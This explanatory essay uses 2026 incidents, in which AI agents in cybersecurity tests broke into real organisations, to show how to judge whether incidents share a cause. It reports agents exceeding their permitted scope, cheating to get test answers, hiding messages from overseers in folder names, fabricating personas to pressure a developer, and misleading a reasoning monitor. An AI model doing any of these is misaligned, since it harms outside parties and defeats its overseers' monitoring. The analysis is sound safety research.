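# How to judge whether a group of AI incidents shares a cause

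## What it means for AI incidents to share a cause

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work through a task over many steps with little human direction. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts clearly outside what its operators intended. When several incidents happen close together, engineers, journalists and legislators tend to look for a single cause. If the incidents do share a cause, one repair may prevent many more, but if they have several causes, that repair leaves most of the danger in place.

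A large example comes from the summer of 2026, when three AI companies and a British government institute disclosed within about two weeks that agents in cybersecurity tests had acted against real organisations or people. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30, and added a fourth incident, from January, in a later assessment (Anthropic, 2026). On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, published its *Incident Report* (2026), and OpenAI (2026) described a separate incident at an outside tester in a post. Meta confirmed an incident of its own a day later. Most of the tests were capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver must break into a machine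 and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Several took place in an environment built by Irregular, a company that AI developers hire to test their models' hacking abilities.

| Who disclosed | When (2026) | Models | Route to the internet | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 21 | Internal research model; GPT-5.6 Sol | Agents exploited an unknown flaw in a software package server | Agents broke into Hugging Face in search of test answers |
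| Anthropic | July 30; fourth incident later | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, an internal research model; later an early Claude Opus 4.6 | A misconfiguration in Irregular's environment left it open | Models gained access to real organisations' systems |
| AISI | August 4 | Mythos 5; GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI switched it on deliberately | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| OpenAI | August 4 | OpenAI models, not named | A misconfiguration in Irregular's environment left it open | A model broke into a real website that shared its fictional target's name |
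| Meta | August 5 | Muse Spark 1.1 | A misconfiguration by Irregular left it open | The model exploited a flaw in another company's service |

Meta gave the shortest account. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Gold quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that an error by Irregular "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet during evaluation". Meta did not name the model, but *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test*, published by SiliconANGLE, says The Information identified it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, reported that Meta was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective. The spokesperson also said the model had behaved "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies".

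To say that a group of AI incidents shares a cause is to make a claim about what would have prevented them. Showing that the incidents resemble each other is not enough, because resemblances are easy to find.

### Incidents, clusters and causes

A cluster is a set of incidents that someone has grouped because they are close in time, place, system or kind. People draw the boundary differently. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* counts the AISI case as the third major disclosure in three weeks, while Osmonbekov, who counted only AI companies, lists Meta third. Both counts are correct, but a cause that fits one list may not fit the other. Irregular's misconfiguration explains the open connection in Meta's test but played no part in AISI's. The list has since grown. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in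 May, also during a test run by Irregular, according to a news report that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his weblog.

The philosopher James Woodward gives the most useful definition of "cause" in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On his interventionist account, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or the probability of Y. Suppose the kitchen light and the fridge go off at the same moment. Replacing either one would not fix the other, but resetting the tripped breaker brings both back. The breaker is the shared cause, and a person can establish this without knowing any physics.

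Woodward requires that the intervention affect Y only through X. If an electrician resets the breaker and changes the bulb on the same visit, the light coming back on does not show whether the breaker was at fault. Companies routinely break this condition after an incident, for good reasons. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tighter isolation of test machines, compulsory monitoring and new alignment training, all introduced within weeks of each other. If such incidents now stop, that alone will not show which of the changes stopped them.

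The same idea has a compact form in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. X causes Y if, for some two settings a and b of X,

P(Y | do(X = a)) ≠ P(Y | do(X = b)).

The "do" marks a setting that someone imposes rather than observes. The formula also shows why a causal claim needs two settings. In "Open internet access caused the incident", the second setting can go unstated because the alternative is obvious. Anthropic makes this claim about its own incidents, believing that none would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. But "The model caused the incident" is incomplete until someone specifies the alternative, which could be another model or a differently trained version of the same one.

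Open access was never enough on its own to cause an incident, however. AISI gave its test agents internet access by design, and it found no unsanctioned action in 112 of the 122 runs. A contributing factor is a condition that helps an incident happen but isn't enough to cause it alone. On Woodward's account, it is still a cause, because changing it would have changed the outcome or its probability. A shared cause is then a condition whose removal would have prevented several incidents in a cluster, or made them much less likely. The same condition can therefore be a contributing factor in each incident and a shared cause of many.

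Investigators can sometimes measure the effect of a contributing factor directly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran without the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get. OpenAI later tested how readily a model compromises infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation, and found that restoring the instructions and software can cut this tendency more than a hundredfold. This is an intervention in Woodward's sense, but it changes two things at once, so it doesn't separate their effects.

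### Five explanations of a cluster

Some clusters have no shared cause. Suppose a company's agents delete the wrong file once a week on average, each time for unrelated reasons. About one week in twelve will have three or more deletions by chance, and no single change would have prevented more than one of them.

A cluster can also appear because people have started to look harder. In interventionist terms, more searching changes the number of known incidents but not the number that occur. For example, Anthropic searched its old test records because OpenAI had disclosed an incident, and in July it found incidents dating back to April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything.

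A third possibility is a shared condition in the environment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta train their models separately, yet models from all three encountered an open connection in Irregular's tests. OpenAI says Irregular told it of related incidents at other labs "from the same testing environment", and Paganini (2026), in *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing*, reports that Irregular confirmed the link for Meta's case. Safety engineers use the term "coupling factor" for a condition that exposes several systems to the same cause. Irregular's tests had a second, smaller coupling factor. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe an exercise in which the fictional target had the same name as a real website, so a model looking for the target found the real site.

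The models themselves may also have something in common. Mythos 5 appears in two of the disclosures. In Anthropic's case, it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store of software for the Python programming language. In AISI's, it invented several people on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used them to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The two cases involved the same model but different operators, tests and routes to the internet. AISI attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in its disclosure to Mythos 5, which was used in 43 of the 122 runs, and 2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was used in 35. These counts suggest that the model contributed, but they are weaker evidence than they seem because most of the 19 actions belong to one long campaign by one agent. Models from different companies might also share a property, for instance if every company's training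 rewarded finishing a task and rarely rewarded giving up. Researchers disagree about whether the 2026 incidents reveal a shared property of this kind.

The last explanation is spread, in which one agent's behaviour causes another's. The AISI agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and later agents in separate runs found them and used them. Spread can also occur between different companies' agents. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that, according to OpenAI, another lab's agent had left in public view. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent had concluded in its written reasoning that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. A second agent then posted "GO" where the first could read it, with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead.

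Spread causes failures differently from the breaker in the kitchen, where preventing one failure does not prevent the other. With spread, the order matters. If someone had deleted what the first agent left behind before the later agents found it, those agents would have had nothing to pick up, but the first agent would have behaved the same way.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and in the OpenAI case they are hard to separate. According to the company's technical report, agents in training runs in May began leaving notes for one another on Artifactory, the internal server from which they fetched software packages. Their environment included shared credentials for that server, which OpenAI had given them. The notes grew into a message board, through which working exploits spread from agent to agent. In early July OpenAI took the server down and rebuilt it, which wiped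 the board. By July 8 agents had made a new one by hiding messages in folder names. OpenAI notes that these agents ran on the internal research model, which had gone through training while the first board existed.

The wipe came close to being an accidental test of whether spread was the cause. If the old messages had been the whole cause, removing them should have ended the communication permanently. It came back within days, which suggests that training had by then made the model tend to look for such channels. OpenAI also found that severe forms of unauthorised communication rose over the course of a training run that fed into this model. This evidence is not conclusive, because the rebuilt server still gave agents somewhere to write. But it is a reason not to treat the five explanations as mutually exclusive, since behaviour that begins through spread can become a property of a model.

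### Levels of description

Two people can disagree about whether the same incidents share a cause and both be right, because they may be looking at different steps in the chain of causes. When a kitchen light and fridge go off together, a tripped breaker explains both, but the breaker may trip for different reasons on two different evenings.

In an interview for Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects that people have lumped different failures together. He says OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic's and Meta's tests were online by accident, and AISI's was online on purpose. But he also says, "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored." These claims are compatible because the first is about how the agents got online and the second is about the lack of monitoring.

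The organizations' own accounts mostly support him. AISI had general security monitoring but nothing built to watch the evaluation as it ran. Anthropic lists real-time monitoring among the measures that would have revealed the problem sooner. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts, but did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

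Even so, "nobody was monitoring" is too simple a description of what happened at OpenAI. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. According to OpenAI, responders traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. People saw the alert and misjudged it, so when the cause is described in slightly more detail, it is less clearly shared with the other incidents.

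It comes apart further when the question is why the models carried on. The incidents that Anthropic reported in July had the same misconfiguration and the same false statement in the prompt, that there was no internet access. In its later assessment Anthropic re-ran the models from points inside the original records after editing what they saw, and the results differed by model:

- **Mythos 5** repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Edits that made this less plausible hardly changed its actions, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
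- **Opus 4.7** wrote that its target was a real company and treated the company as part of the exercise anyway. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often.
- **The internal research model** concluded at first that it was on a replica of the whole internet. It stopped when its reasoning reached the opposite conclusion, but in most of the re-runs it continued the attack.

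This comparison makes it unlikely that one change to the prompt would have worked equally well on all three models, though it was not controlled, because the researchers did not make the same edits to every model. Gemini also differed in that, according to Google, it stopped each of its three intrusions after determining that the systems belonged to a real company.

So these incidents share a cause at the level of the network connection but look different at the level of the model's reasoning. At a more general level they look alike again, since Anthropic now puts its models' conduct under two headings, biased reasoning and recklessness. Any group of incidents has something in common if the description is general enough. "The agent kept pursuing its task" is true of every incident in the table, but also of many runs in which nothing went wrong, so it is nearly useless as an explanation.

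Each level comes with its own intervention, though, so the choice of level is not arbitrary. In July Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (their tendency to act as their developers intend). It has since withdrawn its reasoning, which relied on what the models had written about their own beliefs. On Woodward's account the two diagnoses are compatible, because closing the connection would have prevented the break-ins, and so would a model that reliably stopped at the first good sign of a real target.

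The levels also interact. Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's chain of thought after a run and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They caught the other incidents it tested but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model had insisted in writing that everything was simulated and the monitor also treated this as true. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught such behaviour. Whether a missing monitor counts as the shared cause therefore depends on the kind of monitor and, for those that read the chain of thought after a run, on why the model misbehaved.

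## How incidents are found and counted

Without a monitor, an incident can go unnoticed and never reach the lists where people usually look for shared causes. Before an event enters a database, someone has to notice it, someone has to make it public, and an editor or a program has to decide that it counts as an incident and isn't already listed. Events drop out at each step, and some kinds drop out much more often than others.

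Companies rarely make their own incidents public. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three public databases into 9,001 incidents recorded between January 2016 and September 2026, and found that the organisations providing or running the AI systems reported fewer than 2 percent of them. The incidents of summer 2026 are unusual because the people running the tests made most of them public.

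### Three public databases

Contributors submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and an editor attaches each report to an existing incident or opens a new one. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors check for a specific event, an identifiable harm, the involvement of an AI system and at least one adequate source. They also check that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the system. Incident numbers had reached 1618 for the batch ending in July 2026, and the AIID's *Large language model developers* page now lists incident 1783.

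The AIID normally leaves out model errors that stay inside testing and most events in which a built-in safeguard worked. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as a near harm, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't. The AISI case would qualify as a near harm under this rule because a volunteer developer's refusal kept the malicious code out of a real project. The database therefore holds few of the failures that built-in safeguards caught, which an investigator would want for comparison. Editors can link related incidents, but Atherton and McGregor tell them not to treat such a link as proof of a common cause.

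The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a largely automatic counterpart called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. Event Registry, a news-monitoring platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models label each group that concerns AI as an incident (actual harm), a hazard (plausible future harm) or neither. Another model then compares each new event with the ten most similar ones in AIM to determine whether to merge them.

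At the start of November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,712 entries, but many of them describe no incident. One hazard it listed in September was a bank chief executive's general warning about AI. That month, Allmendinger and colleagues screened the monitor's list of about 17,000 entries for actual harm, merged the duplicates, and were left with 6,129 incidents.

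The automatic grouping also sometimes splits one event into several entries or merges unrelated events into one. AIM adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. An entry dated September 4 combines the Hugging Face break-in with an unrelated copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Two entries dated October 30 cover the same $6.3 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. One attributes it to an AI-driven hack and the other to human hackers with no AI involvement, so whether the theft counts as an AI incident depends on which entry is used.

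AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has the broadest inclusion rule. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became an open repository. Anyone can submit a case through AIAAIC's *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*. Its staff review submissions and are particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in controversies to which a system's secrecy contributed, so a controversy can qualify even if nobody was hurt. AIAAIC and the AIID together supplied 2,872 of the 9,001 incidents in the merged set.

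All three depend heavily on publicity. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that such databases contain only what someone has reported publicly or volunteered. The press prefers surprising or controversial events, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that contributors submit to the AIID only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media, almost all of them from English-language reports. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 424 (46.9 percent) of the AIAAIC incidents it examined were listed under the United States, compared with 53 under China. That gap may reflect who reports incidents more than where they happen.

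New laws will not quickly change this. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act requires some developers to report serious incidents to the authorities but does not require the authorities to publish the reports. The laws in California and New York don't require publication either.

### METR's catalogue of agent incidents

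For research on agents, a smaller and more careful list may seem better than a large database. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI agents, keeps one called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, with 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR began collecting them for a February and March 2026 assessment of the agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

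| Where the incidents came from | Number | How they entered the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models that companies shared | 18 | METR picked the most interesting from a quick review of more than 100 cheating solutions |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 | An AI agent searched public documents, and METR kept every case described in enough detail |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | Same search |
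| Companies in the assessment, anonymously | 2 | The companies shared them |

In a system card, a developer describes a model's tests and known problems. Of the 21 incidents from Anthropic's cards, 13 involve Claude Mythos Preview, seven involve Opus 4.7 and one involves Opus 4.6. A reader who relied only on the public documents could conclude that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's, and that Google's and Meta's never misbehave.

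The catalogue can't show which developer's agents misbehave more often, because the counts also depend on how much each developer writes about its failures. Suppose one developer's agents misbehave in 21 of a million runs and it describes all 21, while another's misbehave in 210 of a million and it describes three. The catalogue would list seven times as many incidents for the first developer, even though its agents misbehave a tenth as often. Nothing in the catalogue rules out a difference like this in either direction, and ranking developers by their counts would also penalise those that are more open about their failures.

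METR's own tests don't yield a rate either. METR found more than 100 successful solutions that it judged to be cheating, and thinks there were probably more attempts that failed. Calculating a rate would require the total number of attempts METR examined, including the honest ones. The 18 published cases are even less suitable, because METR chose them for being interesting. Percentages within the catalogue have the same problem. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both went beyond its permitted scope and deceived someone, but deception makes a case interesting, so the share among all such incidents could be much lower.

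METR also found that none of the agents took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from their logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. These findings cover only incidents that somebody caught, and an agent that had erased its traces would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that companies could leave the assessment silently and redact non-public information about themselves. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

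The catalogue is good evidence that agents from more than one developer do such things, but weaker evidence that they do them for the same reason. The 18 cases from METR's tests may look alike partly because METR designed the tasks and chose which cases to show.

### How searching makes clusters

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, and most of these involve fake videos or images of politicians. After seeing reports of manipulated media around the country's election, Atherton worked backwards through local coverage to find earlier cases. Those cases did occur, but so many appear in the list partly because one editor looked for them. Adding earlier cases also changes old totals, and Our World in Data warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*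 (2025) that the AIID's figures for past years keep changing.

A disclosure can start the same process in other organisations. Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure, identified three incidents the next day, and published them within a week, calling on other labs to do the same. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI scanned about 40,000 old transcripts after its own incident. A transcript records one agent run, including the agent's actions and usually its written reasoning.

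Such a cascade of disclosures makes incidents look closer together in time than they were. Anthropic's incidents date from January and from April onwards, and Google's from May. The incidents were disclosed close together in late summer, but they happened over more than half a year. Several happened before July, so a new model or a change in training that month could not have caused them. The AISI case is an exception, since its tests ran from July 25 to 28, only days after OpenAI's disclosure.

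Anthropic's review also shows that a search can miss incidents. The company first selected 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It wanted to publish quickly, so it had an AI agent search them. This search missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, and that set contained the company's fourth incident. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently.

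Anthropic then ran a much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 percent, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic already knew about all four when the search began, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that finding them had required it.

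A search can miss an incident because it doesn't cover the right transcript, or because the searcher reads the transcript and doesn't recognise the incident. The earlier scan missed the fourth incident because it didn't cover the transcript. Anthropic's wider scan covered over 3,000 times as many transcripts, which made another miss of that kind much less likely.

The wider scan says less about failures of recognition. Ecologists have a method for estimating how many fish are in a lake when they can only catch some of them. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. If one search finds a incidents, another finds b, and m appear in both, the estimated total is

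N = (a × b) / m.

For Anthropic's searches this gives (3 × 4) / 3 = 4, an estimate that would leave no incidents to find. The formula assumes that being found by one search doesn't make an incident more likely to be found by the other. Here an AI system did the reading both times, and Anthropic knew about all four incidents before the wider scan. If such a reader tends to misjudge some incidents, both searches would miss them and the estimate would be too low. This is a realistic worry because Mythos 5's insistence that everything was simulated misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

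Four cases are also too few to test a search. A search that detected only half of such incidents would still have a one in sixteen chance (0.5⁴) of finding all four. So the wider scan makes it unlikely that Anthropic's records hold many more incidents as blatant as these, but it can't rule out a few that are harder to detect. It also doesn't count milder cases.

### Denominators

To turn a count into a rate, one needs a denominator, the number of runs or uses in which an incident could have happened. Mengesha and colleagues argue that raw counts mix three quantities:

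recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms recorded.

If recorded incidents double in a year, the systems may have become twice as dangerous, exposure (the opportunity for harm) may have doubled because people use them twice as much, or journalists may be covering twice as many of the harms. The share of harms that gets reported could be rising or falling. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that public attention to AI raises the number of reports, while growing familiarity lowers it because routine failures stop being news. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This measure corrects for growth in coverage but not for growth in use.

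The cyber-testing incidents show how much depends on the denominator:

| What is counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in Anthropic's first review: 3 | 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,000 |
| Runs involved in those incidents: 6 | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| Incidents after Anthropic's wider scan: 4 | About 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |
| AISI runs with an unsanctioned action: 10 | 122 runs | 1 in 12 |
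| Severely harmful actions by Mythos 5 in a rebuilt exercise | Repeated runs of that exercise | About 4 in 5 |

The apparent rate fell by a factor of more than 2,500 between Anthropic's first review and its wider scan, although the models had not changed. It fell because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts, and a break-in was hardly possible in most of them. A useful denominator would include only runs where the connection was open and the task called for an attack. The 141,006 runs come closer to this, but they cover only the runs where Anthropic thought access was possible, and the review missed some that should have been included.

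The rebuilt exercise is at the other extreme. Anthropic designed it so that the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and Mythos 5 was willing to do serious harm in roughly 80 percent of attempts. That rate applies to one very unfavourable situation and doesn't show how often the situation arises. AISI's figure is also a true rate, because every agent had internet access. However, it covers only two test networks and seven models, and safety filters were switched off for at least the two models that misbehaved. Some agents also followed instructions left by earlier ones, so the 122 runs are not independent trials.

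Mengesha and colleagues propose that analysts settle on a question before they count, in the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is the subject, O the opportunity for harm, R the risk event and T the timeframe. For this cluster, the question might be "Among cybersecurity test runs that had an open internet connection, in how many did the agent break into an outside system in 2026?" Nobody can answer this from the published totals. Mengesha and colleagues treat abstaining as a valid result when even experts can't narrow an estimate to within a factor of a hundred.

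The numerator needs the same care, because the number of entries is a poor guide to the amount of harm. A single entry can stand for one death or for thousands of conversations. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for cases in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but three of the 2025 entries cover whole groups of people and another three describe safety tests. They estimated that the entries represented 2 harms for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

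### How reporting can link unrelated flaws

Selective reporting distorts totals and can also make two unrelated conditions look connected, which matters for claims about shared causes. In an invented set of 1,000 test runs, for example, the network is open by mistake in 100 runs, and the model ignores warnings in 100. The two flaws are unrelated, so they occur together in 10 runs, as chance would predict.

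| | Model ignores warnings | Model heeds warnings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network open | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Network closed | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 runs have an open network, and that the model ignores warnings in 10 percent of runs with either kind of network. If people report only runs with an open network, a model that ignores warnings, or both, the 810 uneventful runs disappear, leaving 190 reports. In these reports, the model still ignores warnings in 10 percent of the open-network runs, but it does so in every closed-network run, because otherwise nobody would have reported it. The missing runs alone create this pattern, which would lead a reader to conclude that incidents come from either a bad network or a bad model, and rarely from both.

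When two flaws each affect whether an incident is reported, looking only at reported cases creates a statistical link between them. Statisticians call this collider bias because, in a diagram of causes, the arrows from both flaws meet, or collide, at "reported".

A different reporting habit can produce the opposite illusion, that unrelated flaws make each other more likely. Journalists like dramatic cases, and a case in which several things went wrong is often more dramatic. Suppose that people report half of the runs with both flaws, 1 percent of those with only one, and 0.1 percent of those with neither. In 100,000 runs with the same proportions as before, they would report 500 runs with both flaws, 90 with only the open network, 90 with only the heedless model, and 81 with neither. The model would ignore warnings in 85 percent of the reported open-network runs but in only 53 percent of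 the other reported runs.

The published incidents of 2026 resemble this second case. An agent could only break into an outside system if it had a route to the internet and carried on when it should have stopped. A run with just one of these conditions would rarely have made the news. Both therefore appear in almost every account, but this is not evidence that one causes the other. To find out whether it does, an investigator would need runs in which nothing went wrong, such as the 112 in which AISI's agents had internet access and took no unsanctioned action.

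## How often clusters arise by chance

Even if every organisation published every incident and no two incidents shared a cause, some months would contain several incidents and others none. So it helps to know how large chance clusters tend to be before looking for a shared cause.

### Four incidents in one month

Suppose a company has one serious incident a month on average, the incidents occur independently of each other, and the underlying rate never changes. The number in any month then follows the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of exactly k incidents when the average is λ:

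P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

With an average of one incident, the probability is 0.368 for none, 0.368 for one, 0.184 for two and 0.061 for three. These add up to 0.981, so the probability of four or more is 0.019, or about 1 in 53.

That figure applies to a month chosen in advance, but people usually notice a bad month first and ask about it afterwards. The chance that at least one month in a year has four or more incidents is 1 − 0.981^12 = 0.21. If the company tracks ten unrelated kinds of incident, such as deleted files and leaked passwords, each averaging one a month, the chance that at least one kind has four or more in some month of the year is 1 − 0.981^120 = 0.90. A safety team that investigated every such month for a shared cause would start at least one pointless investigation in nine years out of ten.

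*Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a Royal Statistical Society report on doctors and nurses suspected of killing patients, gives an example of chance clustering. If 1,000 events fall at random over a year, the chance that at least one day has eight or more is above 93 percent, although the chance for any particular day is below 1 percent. In 1946, R. D. Clarke showed that the pattern of German V-weapon strikes on London during the Second World War closely fitted a random one, although Londoners had had theories about where the weapons fell.

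With a large enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely to happen, a principle Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller (1989) call the law of truly large numbers. They define a coincidence as a surprising combination of events that people see as meaningfully related although no causal link is apparent (MathWorld, *Coincidence*). Their best-known example is a woman who won the New Jersey lottery twice within four months (quoted in Singal 2004, *Coincidences*). The *New York Times* put the odds at 1 in 17 trillion, which is the chance that someone who buys one ticket for each of two lotteries wins both. Diaconis and Mosteller call this the correct answer to a not very relevant question. The relevant question is how often anyone wins twice among the millions of Americans who repeatedly buy tickets. Two statisticians at Purdue University calculated that someone in the country was more likely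 than not to do so within seven years, and that the chance within four months was better than 1 in 30.

AI developers now have samples large enough for very rare events to recur by chance. Anthropic's wider scan covered about 481 million transcripts, so an oddity with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each transcript would appear about 481 times. An investigator who found two of them in the same week, without knowing how many transcripts the scan covered, could easily mistake them for a pattern.

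### When the rate varies

Incident rates usually vary over time, although it is convenient to assume they are constant. Suppose half of all months have an underlying rate of 0.5 incidents and the other half a rate of 1.5. The long-run average is still one a month, but the chance of four or more incidents in a randomly chosen month rises from 0.019 to 0.034, because the higher rate increases the chance of a large cluster by much more than the lower rate reduces it.

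If the rate varies more widely, the effect grows. One common model lets the rate follow an exponential distribution, in which low rates are the most frequent and high ones become steadily rarer. The monthly count then has a geometric distribution, and with an average of μ,

P(k or more) = (μ / (1 + μ))^k.

With μ = 1, the chance of four or more incidents in a month is (1/2)^4, or 0.063, over three times the Poisson figure. The chance of at least one such month in a year rises from 0.21 to 0.54, if each month's rate is independent of the last. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, but here the variance is μ + μ², which is twice the mean when μ = 1. Statisticians call this extra scatter overdispersion.

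AI incident rates probably vary over time, partly because of model releases. Before a release, a developer runs many more tests than usual, which gives agents more opportunities to misbehave. After the release, many users switch to a model whose behavior nobody knows well yet, often with permissions and monitors they set up for the previous one. The rate may then fall as developers fix reported problems. Competitors also tend to release models within weeks of each other, so incidents at several companies could rise together even if the companies share no supplier or test environment. Measuring the size of this effect would require developers' own counts of runs and incidents.

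If a new model's release raised the incident rate, it meets the definition of a shared cause, because holding it back would have prevented some of the incidents. But the release may have raised the rate in several unrelated ways, and then identifying it as the cause doesn't help an engineer much in finding what to fix.

When incidents spread between agents, each one makes another more likely, which also produces overdispersion. Monthly totals alone aren't enough to distinguish this from a varying rate, so investigators have to check whether the later agents had any contact with what the earlier ones left behind, as AISI's agents did on GitHub. The calculation also depends on what counts as one event. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI reported belong to one agent's campaign, so treating them as 19 independent incidents in a Poisson formula would make the cluster look far more improbable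 than it was.

### Drawing the target after the shots

In an old joke, a Texan fires at the side of a barn, paints a target around the tightest group of holes and calls himself a sharpshooter. Decision Science News' *The Texas sharpshooter story* traces the joke's use in academic writing to a 1977 article by Seymour Grufferman on Hodgkin's disease. Grufferman objected to published clusters of leukaemia in which researchers had noticed two or more cases in one place, and only then chosen the area and period that made the cases look most concentrated. He wrote that such clusters show that cases can occur close together, but not whether this is more than chance.

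Statisticians correct for this with a scan statistic, a method that Joseph Naus began publishing on in the 1960s. In its simplest form, the analyst slides a window of fixed length along the whole period and notes the largest number of incidents it ever contains. The analyst then works out how often the largest number would be that high if the incidents had fallen at random. For a company with one incident a month on average, the choice of window changes the answer a great deal:

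| Incidents within a month | In a month named in advance | In some calendar month of a year | In any month-long period of a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 0.019 | 0.21 | about 0.43 |
| 5 or more | 0.004 | 0.04 | about 0.13 |
| 6 or more | 0.0006 | 0.007 | about 0.03 |

The last column is higher than the one before it because it also counts clusters that straddle the end of a month. Someone who accepts a false alarm in one year out of twenty can act on four incidents if they named the month beforehand, but needs six if they pick the worst 30 days of the year afterwards.

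Often the length of the window is open too. Martin Kulldorff extended the method in 1997 to windows of varying size, and to maps as well as timelines. The analyst tries many windows and gives each a score,

(c / E)^c × ((C − c) / (C − E))^(C − c),

where C is the total number of incidents, c is the number inside the window and E is the number that a constant rate would put there. The score is how many times better the data fit two rates, one inside the window and one outside, than a single rate throughout. With 12 incidents in a year and four of them in one month, it is 4^4 × (8/11)^8, or about 20.

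The score of 20 is the highest from a search over many windows, so it is weaker evidence than the same score from a single window chosen in advance. To correct for this, a computer scatters the 12 incidents at random over the year, perhaps 999 times, and repeats the full search each time. If 200 of the random years contain a window that scores at least as high, the corrected probability is (200 + 1) / 1,000, or about 0.2. This works because the computer picks the best window from each random year, just as the analyst did from the real data.

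A scan corrects only for the choices it includes. If an analyst also chose the kind of incident after seeing the records, the scan of the random data has to search across kinds of incident too. The expected number E also has to account for exposure, such as the number of tests run. If a developer ran three times as many tests in July as in June, three times as many incidents in July would be no surprise.

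People made several such choices about the summer 2026 incidents, including grouping them by disclosure date and counting only those from cybersecurity tests. These boundaries are sensible, but people chose them after seeing the cases.

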